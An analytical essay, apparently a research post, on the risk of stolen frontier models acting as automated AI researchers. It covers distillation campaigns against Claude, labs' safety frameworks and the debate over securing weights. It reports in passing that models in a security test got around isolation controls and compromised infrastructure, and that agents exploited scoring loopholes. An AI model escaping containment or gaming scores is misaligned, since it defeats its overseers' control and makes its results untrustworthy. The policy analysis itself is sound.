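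bigsnarfdude points out that Claude had almost certainly read about GRPO, so nobody can tell whether the agent derived the idea or remembered it. The later fixes, which came from running experiments and diagnosing what went wrong, are better evidence of research ability. A thief may not care about the difference when a technique is public. It matters for secret ones, which the model can't have read about unless its developer trained it on them.

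One way around the problem is to make a model forget. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models not to recall a famous algorithm, such as Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths, and then gave them programming problems that called for it. They did this for 20 algorithms, one at a time. The table shows how many each model recovered at least once.

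| Help given | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 11 |
| A hint about the general approach | 13 | 9 | 14 |
| A step-by-step explanation | 20 | 16 | 20 |

There were nine algorithms that no model recovered without hints. These models are far weaker than the one a thief would want, and the forgetting may have been incomplete, so the counts are weak evidence of what a leading model could do. The effect of the hints is more relevant. The hint about the general approach, which is roughly what a thief gets from a finished model, helped a little. The step-by-step explanation, which is closer to a stolen recipe, helped far more.

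Du and Chung's agents were stronger, and they had to make findings rather than write programs. They recovered about three quarters of the findings from the first paper, 70 per cent from the second and 42 per cent from the third. The models were released after at least the first paper, which appeared in 2025, so it may have been in their training data. But memorization can't fully explain the result, because the same models recovered less than a fifth of that paper's findings when they ran in AI Scientist-v2.

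Cleaner evidence comes from a question that had no published answer when the models finished training. A model can pass on a trait, such as a liking for cats, to another model through training data made up only of numbers. Station's agents found that this effect is strongest when fine-tuning changes the second model by a moderate amount. Researchers reported the same pattern in a paper released after the models' training data ended. The agents also found a way to restore the effect where it had failed, which Du and Chung believe is new. But Du and Chung picked out the promising findings by hand, so this shows what agents can do at their best.

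The agents were still weak at choosing what to study. Du and Chung asked an author of the first paper to rate 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond its findings, and three quarters scored one or two out of five. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, from July 2026, proposes a test that avoids the memory problem by having agents tackle the central question of an unpublished paper, whose authors then grade the work. The test has covered only two papers so far.

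The agents in the study by Yang and colleagues mostly reused what people had already done. Yang and colleagues broke down published methods for each task into their component choices and compared the agents' methods with them. Nearly half the agents' methods involved the same choices as an existing one, and 96.8 per cent stayed within the range of designs that people had used. Ten of the 72 runs matched or beat the best human result, eight of them on the same task. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found a similar pattern in 252 solutions to AI research problems, only three of which counted as novel. Agents that departed from standard techniques were more likely to be exploiting a loophole in the scoring.

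Both studies gave agents narrow tasks, and Yang and colleagues limited each run to one old chip for a day. The models date from around the first half of 2026, so newer ones may do better.

The share of its own recipe that a stolen model could recover therefore depends on the kind of secrets involved. If they are mostly good combinations of published ideas, agents skilled at recombining ideas would find many of them, given the chips to try enough combinations. The agents would be much less likely to find an idea that is not similar to any published one. The thief would also not know which techniques were missing, and so could not tell when the search was finished.

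## What distillation has delivered so far

No theft of a leading developer's weights is on the public record, so nobody can check how much research a stolen model has done for a thief. There is more evidence about distillation. American companies and agencies have publicly accused specific Chinese developers of it, sometimes giving the number of accounts and requests involved, and outsiders can test the models those developers have released since. The accusations are fairly convincing about what the Chinese companies collected, but it is harder to establish how much that data improved their models. Two researchers who train models professionally think it helped less than the American government believes.

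### Accusations and replies

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. According to Interconnects, OpenAI complained that DeepSeek had manipulated its interface into revealing hidden reasoning traces. In February 2026, Defense One (2026) reported, OpenAI told members of the House China committee that it had seen signs of continuing attempts, "including through new, obfuscated methods".

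The first detailed figures came on 23 February, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges between Claude and three Chinese companies, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, for 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, made about 150,000, less than 1 per cent. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that spread requests across networks of accounts, in one case more than 20,000 at once.

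Anthropic said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax before the company released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memo on "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American AI (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The memo named no companies. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic told two senators that operators linked to Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, through almost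 25,000 fraudulent accounts. This campaign began the day before Kratsios's memo and was larger than any in Anthropic's February post. It averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 a day for each account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so the accounts would have been hard to tell from those of ordinary customers when examined one at a time.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and claimed that it performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5 (Gordon, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, 2026). Six days later, Kratsios posted that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). The government does not appear to have published that information.

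The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the broadest accusation in a joint advisory on 8 September. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that knowing about the campaigns is a much weaker charge than directing them.

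Some of the agencies' evidence is inconsistent. They listed twelve American models that they said DeepSeek had distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the next month. According to Epoch AI's release dates, at least eight of the twelve came out after R1. DeepSeek updated both models in the spring of 2025, which could account for a few. But GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, after the period the agencies gave. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download. These problems don't refute the main charge, which Anthropic's logs support, but they make the lists a poor guide to which American models were used to train which Chinese ones.

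None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web, while a Chinese embassy spokesman called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. China's Ministry of Commerce had already said that the charge over K3 had no evidence behind it and ignored how soon Chinese models now appear after American ones, in a statement that Georgetown University's CSET translated, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. On 9 September the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if Washington took action, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

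CSET notes that the ministry denied the distillation had happened while also arguing that everybody does it. The second argument is no defence against the complaint about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of use. It is stronger as a charge of hypocrisy, since American AI companies face lawsuits from artists, authors and media organisations who accuse them of illegally training on copyrighted work, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes.

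Much of the collecting targeted reasoning traces. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already given and write it out step by step. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's traces too. An October 2026 report described a flaw, now public, that exposed reasoning traces to reuse.

### What the copied text would cost

Anthropic counted exchanges rather than tokens, so Lambert, writing in Interconnects, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. The table applies the same assumption to all four campaigns against Claude and estimates their cost at the June 2026 prices for Claude Opus 4.8 listed by Vector Engineering Lab. These are $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Lambert's figure doesn't separate input from output, so one column assumes that all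 the tokens were output and the other assumes ten input tokens for each output token.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Tokens | Cost if Claude wrote them all | Cost at ten read for each written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | $40,000 to $90,000 | $10,000 to $26,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | $0.9 million to $2.1 million | $0.2 million to $0.6 million |
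| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | $3.3 million to $8.1 million | $0.9 million to $2.2 million |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 290 to 720 billion | $7.2 million to $18 million | $2 million to $4.9 million |

Every figure would double at Fable 5's prices. The second cost column is probably more accurate for MiniMax and Alibaba, because most of the tokens are ones the agent has already seen. An agent working on software usually rereads the whole conversation at each step. According to the agencies, the companies also paid less than list price where they could, by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers.

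Lambert's 150 to 400 billion tokens would therefore cost between $1 million and $10 million at the Opus price. RAND estimated that training GPT-4, now an old model, cost $78 million. Developers don't publish what their newest models cost, but Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that GPT-5 took about 19 times as much computing power to train as DeepSeek's V3. At V3's cost per calculation, that would be roughly $110 million. The distillation bill is small compared with the cost of an American training run, but it could exceed the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3.

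The agencies call that $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. If they mean the money DeepSeek paid for the data, Anthropic's count gives their claim little support, since DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would add less than 2 per cent. But Anthropic counted only the use of Claude that it detected and didn't say when it happened, so DeepSeek may have collected far more from OpenAI's models. If the agencies mean what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good data itself, the sum could be much bigger, but they gave no estimate.

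A low price also weakens the argument that the companies must depend on distillation because they go to such trouble to do it. A company that expects to spend tens of millions on a model would pay one or two million for even a modest improvement.

### How much it helped

The agencies infer from the size and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. They also say it shortens development significantly, but don't say by how many months. Anthropic wrote in February that the Chinese developers' rapid advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It argued for chip export controls in the same post, and that argument would be harder to make if the developers were catching up on their own.

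The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* adds evidence of intent. It finds a deliberate effort in Chinese research papers to distil step-by-step reasoning, where American developers have their clearest lead. It also finds some work on avoiding detection, much of it by researchers tied to the army, the defence industry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. These papers show that researchers in China consider distillation worth studying, but they can't show what it added to a commercial model such as Kimi.

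Lambert wrote in February that the fully open model Olmo 3 learned from about 20 billion tokens of worked examples after its pre-training, and that a set ten times that size would be quite reasonable. Moonshot and MiniMax had together collected enough distilled text to fill the larger set, and he thought it could meaningfully improve their post-training. He expected the amount DeepSeek collected to have a negligible effect.

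In August, Lambert argued in *How distillation is used today* that, as Beren also holds, distilled examples help most at the start of post-training, before the long stretch of reinforcement learning. As developers have scaled up reinforcement learning, those first examples have contributed a smaller share of final performance. Lambert makes an exception for subjects that are new to the student model. For example, a first set of answers from a frontier model would probably help a lot on CritPt, a physics benchmark where American models are far ahead.

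Third-party notes on Moonshot's *Kimi K3* describe a recipe of this kind. Moonshot first trained K3 on examples, then used reinforcement learning to produce nine specialist versions, and finally trained a single model to imitate the specialists. The last stage is also distillation, but the teachers are Moonshot's own, so Moonshot needs no one's permission and can see their full probabilities. Text from Claude could have influenced the first stage and perhaps helped with grading in the second.

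Beren thinks American developers do much the same thing with people as teachers. They pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to have experts solve problems and write down their reasoning. China has plenty of such experts, but a model is cheaper and easier to manage. If an expert charged $50 per worked answer, it would cost $50 million to buy a million answers, which is about the usual size of a set according to Lambert. Claude could write a million answers of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens for $250,000 to $625,000. On this view, an effective ban on distillation would raise Chinese companies' costs more than it would weaken their models.

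MiniMax redirected half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day. It had little reason to do that if the choice of teacher hardly mattered, so its behaviour counts somewhat against the sceptics. Lambert reports that open research projects have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers and often do best with a smaller one, but MiniMax evidently thought the newest was worth trying.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether Fable 5 helped train K3. The agencies say Moonshot extracted significant Fable 5 data to train K3, while Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on it as a teacher. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June and disabled it worldwide for a time after the Commerce Department's order on 12 June, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Moonshot therefore had about six weeks at most to use Fable 5, which was unavailable for part of that time, and the examples would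 have been most useful at the start of post-training. Moonshot could have collected a lot of Fable 5's output and still gained little from it before K3's release. The ministry's point about short intervals is a good one here, but it doesn't apply to the older Claude models that Moonshot had been querying since 2025.

K3 also contains work that could not have come from Claude's text. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Moonshot attributes a self-reported 2.5-fold gain in training efficiency over the previous Kimi model to a sparser design, two changes in architecture, and better training and data recipes. Some of the better data could have come from Claude, but the architecture did not.

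The White House memo conceded that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic's *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (2026) argued the next day that this was already out of date, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.AI's GLM 5.1. K3 has since passed Fable 5 on WebDev Arena, a leaderboard for building web pages, by 1,678 points to 1,634, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 44-point lead means winning about 56 per cent of direct comparisons.

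A student model can overtake its teacher this way because its training continues after the copying stops. Lambert's example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which was for a while better than the larger Opus that he believes helped train it. The memo's line is still a reasonable description of imitation alone.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many months or benchmark points any Chinese developer has gained from distillation. The direct way to get one would be to train the same model twice, once with text from American models and once with the best substitute, and compare the two versions after reinforcement learning. A company such as Moonshot could do this on a small scale but would have little reason to publish the result.

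### The gap with American models

Without such a comparison, people often argue from the gap between Chinese and American models, but recent measures of that gap disagree. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index as finding that the gap has effectively closed, while Epoch AI puts the average gap since 2023 at seven months.

| Source | What it compares | Estimate |
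|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American models on an index of many benchmarks | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months on average |
| IFP, 2026 | American and Chinese capabilities | About 8 months |
| Stanford, 2026 | American and Chinese model performance | Effectively closed |

The rows measure different things. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but Chinese companies keep some models closed, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Lambert also thinks Chinese developers approach benchmarks in a way that makes the gap look slightly smaller than it is. The gap also fluctuates because companies release models only every few weeks or months, so a follower's lag grows daily until its next release and then drops suddenly.

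scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, separates two questions that these figures tend to blur. One is how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now, which is what the table reports. The other is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The second depends on forecasts of compute, talent and help from AI, and it can be much longer than the first if the leader's models are speeding up its research.

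If Chinese companies relied on distilling American models, they would be expected to trail by a steady gap of several months. They could query each new American model only after its release, and would then need a roughly constant time to collect its output, train on it and release their own model. But the gap would also stay steady if the two sides improved at the same rate without any contact. Ideas spreading through published papers and job moves would have a similar effect, as would a growing American advantage in chips that better distillation happened to offset.

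A shortage of chips alone could produce a gap about as large as the one observed. Epoch AI's estimates imply that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used about 16 times as much training compute as Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out three months later. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, as it did on the older trends, a 16-fold shortage would put an equally skilled developer about a year behind. Kimi K2 Thinking was nearly seven months behind, since it scored 145 on Epoch AI's index and OpenAI's o3 had passed that level in April.

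That leaves about five months for everything that helped Moonshot keep up, including distillation, its own efficiency gains and any tuning to benchmarks. If the GPT-5 estimate is twice the true figure, the shortage explains nine months, leaving about two. On these rough numbers, it is hard to see how distillation could have saved Moonshot a year unless it was otherwise much worse at training than OpenAI.

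A long interruption in access would be better evidence. If Chinese developers depended on American models, the gap should widen within a model generation or so of losing access, but if the gap is mainly due to chips, it should hardly change. The weeks when nobody could use Fable 5 were too short a period to test this, and resellers could still reach other American models.

### Whether research ability came with it

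For somebody who wants an automated AI researcher, which skills the companies copied matters more than the average gap. The three campaigns in Anthropic's February post targeted coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning, which Anthropic calls Claude's most distinctive abilities. Moonshot also targeted data analysis and computer use. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria, which can supply the scores for reinforcement learning. Anthropic says such campaigns can collect tens of thousands of practice tasks as well as answers.

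An automated researcher needs most of these skills, but none of the lists includes choosing which experiment to run or recognizing when a promising small result won't hold up in a full-sized training run. The agencies' lists do include phrases such as "reinforcement learning" and "SFT optimization" (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, or training on worked examples). These could mean that a company asked Claude how to train a model, or only that it used Claude's answers as training data. Asking how to train a model would be much closer to copying a researcher.

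According to the agencies, MiniMax went further and used Anthropic's Claude Code to write, analyse and refine its own internal software. This was renting the model, since Claude did the work directly. Developers who rely on Claude Code for internal software already get some of what a thief would want from the weights, for as long as their account lasts.

Researchers have tested at least one accused company's model on AI research tasks. Yang and colleagues tested GLM 5.2, made by Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI), and Claude Opus 4.8 on six machine-learning problems, and GLM 5.2 ranked narrowly ahead. The agencies say that Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus output by mid-2026. It is unclear how much of that output went into GLM 5.2, and the study had no version of the model trained without it, so the ranking can't show that distillation produced the research ability.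 But the result does show that a company accused of distillation can have a model as good as a leading American one on short, scored research problems.

Other tests are less direct. In one, according to Neurohive, K3 worked for 48 hours without human help and designed and verified a prototype chip for running language models, which reached over 8,700 tokens a second in simulation. The model could check its progress because a chip design has clear size and timing limits to meet. Elliot Arledge tested the earlier Kimi K2.7-Code on a public benchmark of GPU kernels and found it "more honest but not more capable", according to The Executive Brief's *Kimi K2.7-Code claims 30% fewer thinking tokens, but independent checks raise doubts*.

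A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* credits K3's quality to Moonshot's skill at post-training, but predicts that K3 will be less useful than Claude Opus on long tasks that Moonshot could not cover thoroughly with reinforcement learning. Open-ended research is probably one of these tasks, because it is slow to practise and often has no clear score.

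## What developers and governments have done, and the objections

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a safety framework, a document that lists dangerous abilities a model might develop and the protection each one requires. All three frameworks have included skill at AI research among those abilities and linked it to the security of the weights. The table gives the thresholds the companies set in 2025.

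| Developer | What the model can do | Security for its weights |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates | RAND level 3 |
| Google DeepMind | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI algorithms, at a similar cost | RAND level 4 |
| Anthropic | Can do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher | The company's own ASL-3 standard |
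| Anthropic | Dramatically accelerates progress, fitting roughly two years' worth into one | At least ASL-4, meant to stop theft by states |
| OpenAI | Helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | The company's own "High" standard |
| OpenAI | Fully automates AI research, or delivers a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Development stops until OpenAI has defined a "Critical" standard |

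Google DeepMind's reasoning was the closest to Aschenbrenner's. When it assigned these levels in February 2025, it said that if such models spread uncontrolled, society might struggle to manage the pace of AI development. Its first framework, in May 2024, set a threshold at a threefold speed-up in algorithmic progress but did not specify how much security that required. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, had a general rule that the company would harden its security once a model reached high risk in any category.

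These commitments are weaker than they look in a table. Google DeepMind offers its security levels as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that one company's precautions do less good if its competitors take none. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it will do alone from what it thinks every developer should do, and dropped its pledge never to train a model without adequate safeguards in place. One of its reasons was that RAND considered SL5 impossible for now without help from national security agencies.

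OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a "High" model before the company deploys it. For a "Critical" model, the most dangerous kind, it requires them during development, whether or not OpenAI ever plans to release the model, so the rule would cover an internal research model. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), but was still using it in September. That month, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level, because of its hacking ability.

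Anthropic tightened its security under ASL-3 in May 2025, and OpenAI did so under its High standard that July, because their models might help someone make biological weapons, not because of the models' research ability.

### A threshold crossed without the security

On 10 November 2026, shortly before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research, which concerns a doubling of the pace of AI progress. The company based this decision on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, put that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty.

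Anthropic's 2025 policy would have required protection against state-level theft at about this point. The company does not have that protection, judging by its own August risk report and the security reviews reported in December. The wording of the threshold has since changed, so Anthropic is not breaking any promise now in force, but this is the situation the 2025 rule was written to prevent.

Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. Under the 2025 definition, the company would not have reached even its lower research threshold, so it would have no research-related reason to reach level three.

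### The steps of late 2026

Anthropic has since delayed pre-training its next model from November to January, at the earliest, mainly to secure its weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement from Dario Amodei's November essay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that no incident or suspected incident prompted the delay, and that Amodei may extend it if the work has not gone well enough by January.

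In that passage Amodei doesn't say who might steal the weights or what they would do with them. He does note that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, a lead that theft would threaten. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought the case for guarding weights had grown stronger because Chinese companies were finding distillation harder. If so, theft becomes more attractive to them. Another commenter wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pre-training and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway, which outsiders can't rule out.

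Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei presents this as a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei suggests that legislation start with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. These waits are meant to keep people in charge of the process, not to address theft.

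A waiting period should take security into account, because a thief would not be bound by it. Someone who copied the model on the day it was finished could use it for research while its owner was still holding it back. The number of chips the thief had would limit the gain. With a fifth of the owner's research compute, a thief could do about 18 days of the owner's work during a 90-day wait, and about three days' worth during a 14-day wait. If a rival had nearly as many chips as the owner, a long wait without good security could give that rival most of the time the wait was meant to provide.

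OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, is mostly about what a model might do on its own or for a malicious customer. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Its August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, gave two reasons for stronger safeguards: Astra's hacking ability, and an incident in which OpenAI's models got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cutting internet access also makes it harder to copy weights out, so these measures help against thieves whether or not OpenAI had theft in mind. The measures would do less against an administrator with legitimate access to the servers.

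### What governments require

Governments have mostly asked developers to explain their security without setting a standard for it. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish how they protect the weights of unreleased models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to state which attackers their security is meant to stop. A company with modest protection can comply with either by describing that protection accurately. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* responds to such rules. No American federal law appears to require a particular security level for weights.

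Amodei wants Congress to go further. Under the principles in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a company would have to assess security risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block either step. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls on governments to require frontier developers, and the companies that run their models, to secure the systems they control.

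### Whether anyone can keep a leading state out

Such rules would achieve little if the security they require is unattainable. Habryka thinks attackers have an overwhelming advantage against any system that needs internet access or that thousands of people can reach, and that keeping weights from a state would be unprecedented in computer security. jbash largely agreed in the exchange with Greenblatt. Many past attacks support their view. Brundage mentions the millions of security clearance files that Chinese hackers stole from the American government, and Natanz, the Iranian nuclear site that Israel and the United States sabotaged despite serious efforts to protect it.

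Automated researchers may themselves make the weights harder to protect. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models were taking part in a security test with reduced safeguards. They got around the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. A developer that runs many automated researchers in its data centre is putting capable hackers inside the defences that protect the weights.

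Brundage replies that some secrets stay secret while in constant use. The private keys that underpin secure websites would be worth billions to a thief, and their owners routinely protect them. Nuclear weapons have to be ready for use at any time, yet nobody has stolen one and set it off in a city. Neither comparison is exact. A private key is tiny and can stay inside a single tamper-resistant device, whereas a frontier model has to run on thousands of chips. On the other hand, the Natanz attackers only had to get a small program in, while a weight thief has to get terabytes out.

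Brundage's plan takes advantage of the weights' size. Several people would have to approve any transfer of the weights out of the data centre, and hardware at both ends of each cable would limit the kinds and volume of data that could pass. He would also invest in confidential computing, which protects data even while chips process it. When he wrote, soon after the release of GPT-4.5 in early 2025, confidential computing did not yet work for production-size models.

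Another reply is that weights don't have to stay secret for very long. Suppose a developer has only a 50 per cent chance of protecting its weights for two years, far short of the 80 to 90 per cent that Greenblatt wanted. If the risk is the same every month, the chance of protecting a model for the six months when it is the best available is about 84 per cent. That is a reason not to give up on protecting weights, but the assumption of a steady risk is optimistic, because an intruder who has already been inside the network for a year could take the next model on the day it is finished.

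Brundage's goal is to make stealing a model cost more than building one. That would deter a company with enough money and chips to build its own, but not the kind of thief the argument about stolen researchers concerns, a government that can't build an automated researcher at any price.

### What strict security costs

Even achievable security may be too burdensome. Brundage worries mainly about lost time rather than money. If a company restricts access to a model, fewer people can contribute to it, and if it divides up what its staff know, fewer people look at each problem. Some traditional security methods would badly damage a company. American AI companies, for example, couldn't require a security clearance from everyone because they depend on many non-citizens. Brundage thinks a company could not accept a measure that slowed its research by half or drove its researchers to a competitor.

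Companies also have poor incentives to protect their models. If a state steals a model quietly, the public may never learn of it and the company may lose nothing, while the whole country bears the harm. This is a good argument for public funding. Brundage proposes that governments fund confidential computing and free, well-documented designs for interfaces that let staff use and fine-tune a model without touching the weights, so that each company doesn't have to pay to develop its own.

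Some figures now exist for the overhead of safeguards, but none is for weight security in particular. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds about 20 per cent to the computing power they need. Even if that increase applied to all of a leader's compute, a fivefold compute advantage over a rival would fall only to about 4.2-fold.

Anthropic's delay appears to slow research even less. The AI Futures Project modelled it in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and estimated that six weeks without pre-training would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. (Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.) The 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout. Amodei, by contrast, calls six weeks "very substantial"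 in a race between companies that are often only months apart. Both can be right, since a company may lose customers to a competitor's newer model without falling far behind in research. Lifland's figure is more relevant to weighing security against technical progress, and it suggests that a developer can stop to build better defences without losing much progress.

Permanent compartments slow people down every day, unlike a one-off delay, but automation may reduce that burden too. Agents can work inside the data centre, next to the weights, and send out only short summaries, so the trillions of tokens they write never need to leave. An internal research model, which is the kind most worth stealing, doesn't need the high-bandwidth outside connections required to serve millions of customers.

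### Whether secure weights speed up the race

Habryka also objects that good security might make things more dangerous. A country whose spies can't steal its rival's best model has to guess how good that model is. Habryka gives the example of two equally matched sides that each think there is a 30 per cent chance of being well behind. If being behind would be a disaster, both will invest more to be safe. Each then sees the other speeding up and invests more again.

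Securing model weights may also give both sides more reason to race, because the winner could keep its advantage for years. If the loser can quickly steal the winner's model, winning brings only a short lead and losing is not so bad. This effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

The comparison with counting warheads is flawed because stealing a model also gives the thief the model itself, and with it a faster way of building the next one. A theft intended to calm the race would leave two countries with an automated researcher instead of one.

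Rivals might be able to check on each other without stealing model weights. A developer could give a rival limited query access, but the rival could not tell whether it was talking to the best model or whether someone had weakened it. Embedded evaluators are more promising because they can look inside a company. But as METR's visit to Anthropic showed, little of what they learn may become public. The Chinese government would have to trust inspectors it had not chosen, or send its own.

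Greenblatt replies to Habryka that weak security won't discourage companies from building these models, because they will build them for commercial reasons whether or not somebody can steal them. He argues that it will let China steal a model that makes research ten times faster. The American government will then rush to secure the company and race a rival that has the same model. Strong security put in place earlier would have given the leader more time to slow down and a stronger position in negotiations. By tlevin's most cautious figures, keeping the weights safe gives the leader an extra 12 months.

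Greenblatt doubted that a company would voluntarily pause to install such security, especially if progress was fast. Anthropic's delay is slight evidence that a company might, although six weeks is far too short to reach SL5.

The reply depends on the leader spending its extra time on caution, which nothing requires it to do. The time may also be too short. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China, so he wants an international agreement. In that case, secure weights are mainly useful for bargaining. They would still matter during the negotiations, because an agreement to slow down is worth little if one side can steal the other's model and keep developing it in secret.

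### What each view would protect first

A security budget has to start somewhere, and the rival views about theft lead to different starting points.

| What matters most | Protect first | What the money buys | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model as a researcher | Weights, beginning with internal models | Isolated data centres, caps on outgoing traffic, several people's approval for any copy | Recipes in the heads of staff |
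| What people know | Staff and documents | Vetting, compartments, guarded experiment records, limits on what internal assistants can read | A model that could rediscover the recipes |
| Computing power | Chips | Action against smuggling, tighter export rules, checks on who rents foreign data centres | Uses of a stolen model that need few chips |
| Customer access | Accounts and outputs | Identity checks, monitoring, hidden reasoning traces, refusal of some research tasks | Internal models, which customers can't reach |

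A company can pay for most of these measures itself, but only governments can control chips. Amodei is asking for both money and rules. As well as delaying a training run to protect weights, he supports three bills in Congress, including one on chip security. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) also favours the chip security bill.

Brundage would protect weights first. He accepts that algorithmic secrets are valuable, but thinks it would cost too much to protect most of them. Those secrets are useful only to someone with the chips to apply them, and governments have some control over chips. Weights are much easier to secure. A developer could agree with RAND that know-how is more valuable and still spend its next dollar on protecting weights, because it would buy more protection there.

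The choice is less stark for a developer whose agents do most of the research. If it keeps the agents' records in the same isolated data centre as the weights, the same defences protect both, though not the summaries sent to staff.
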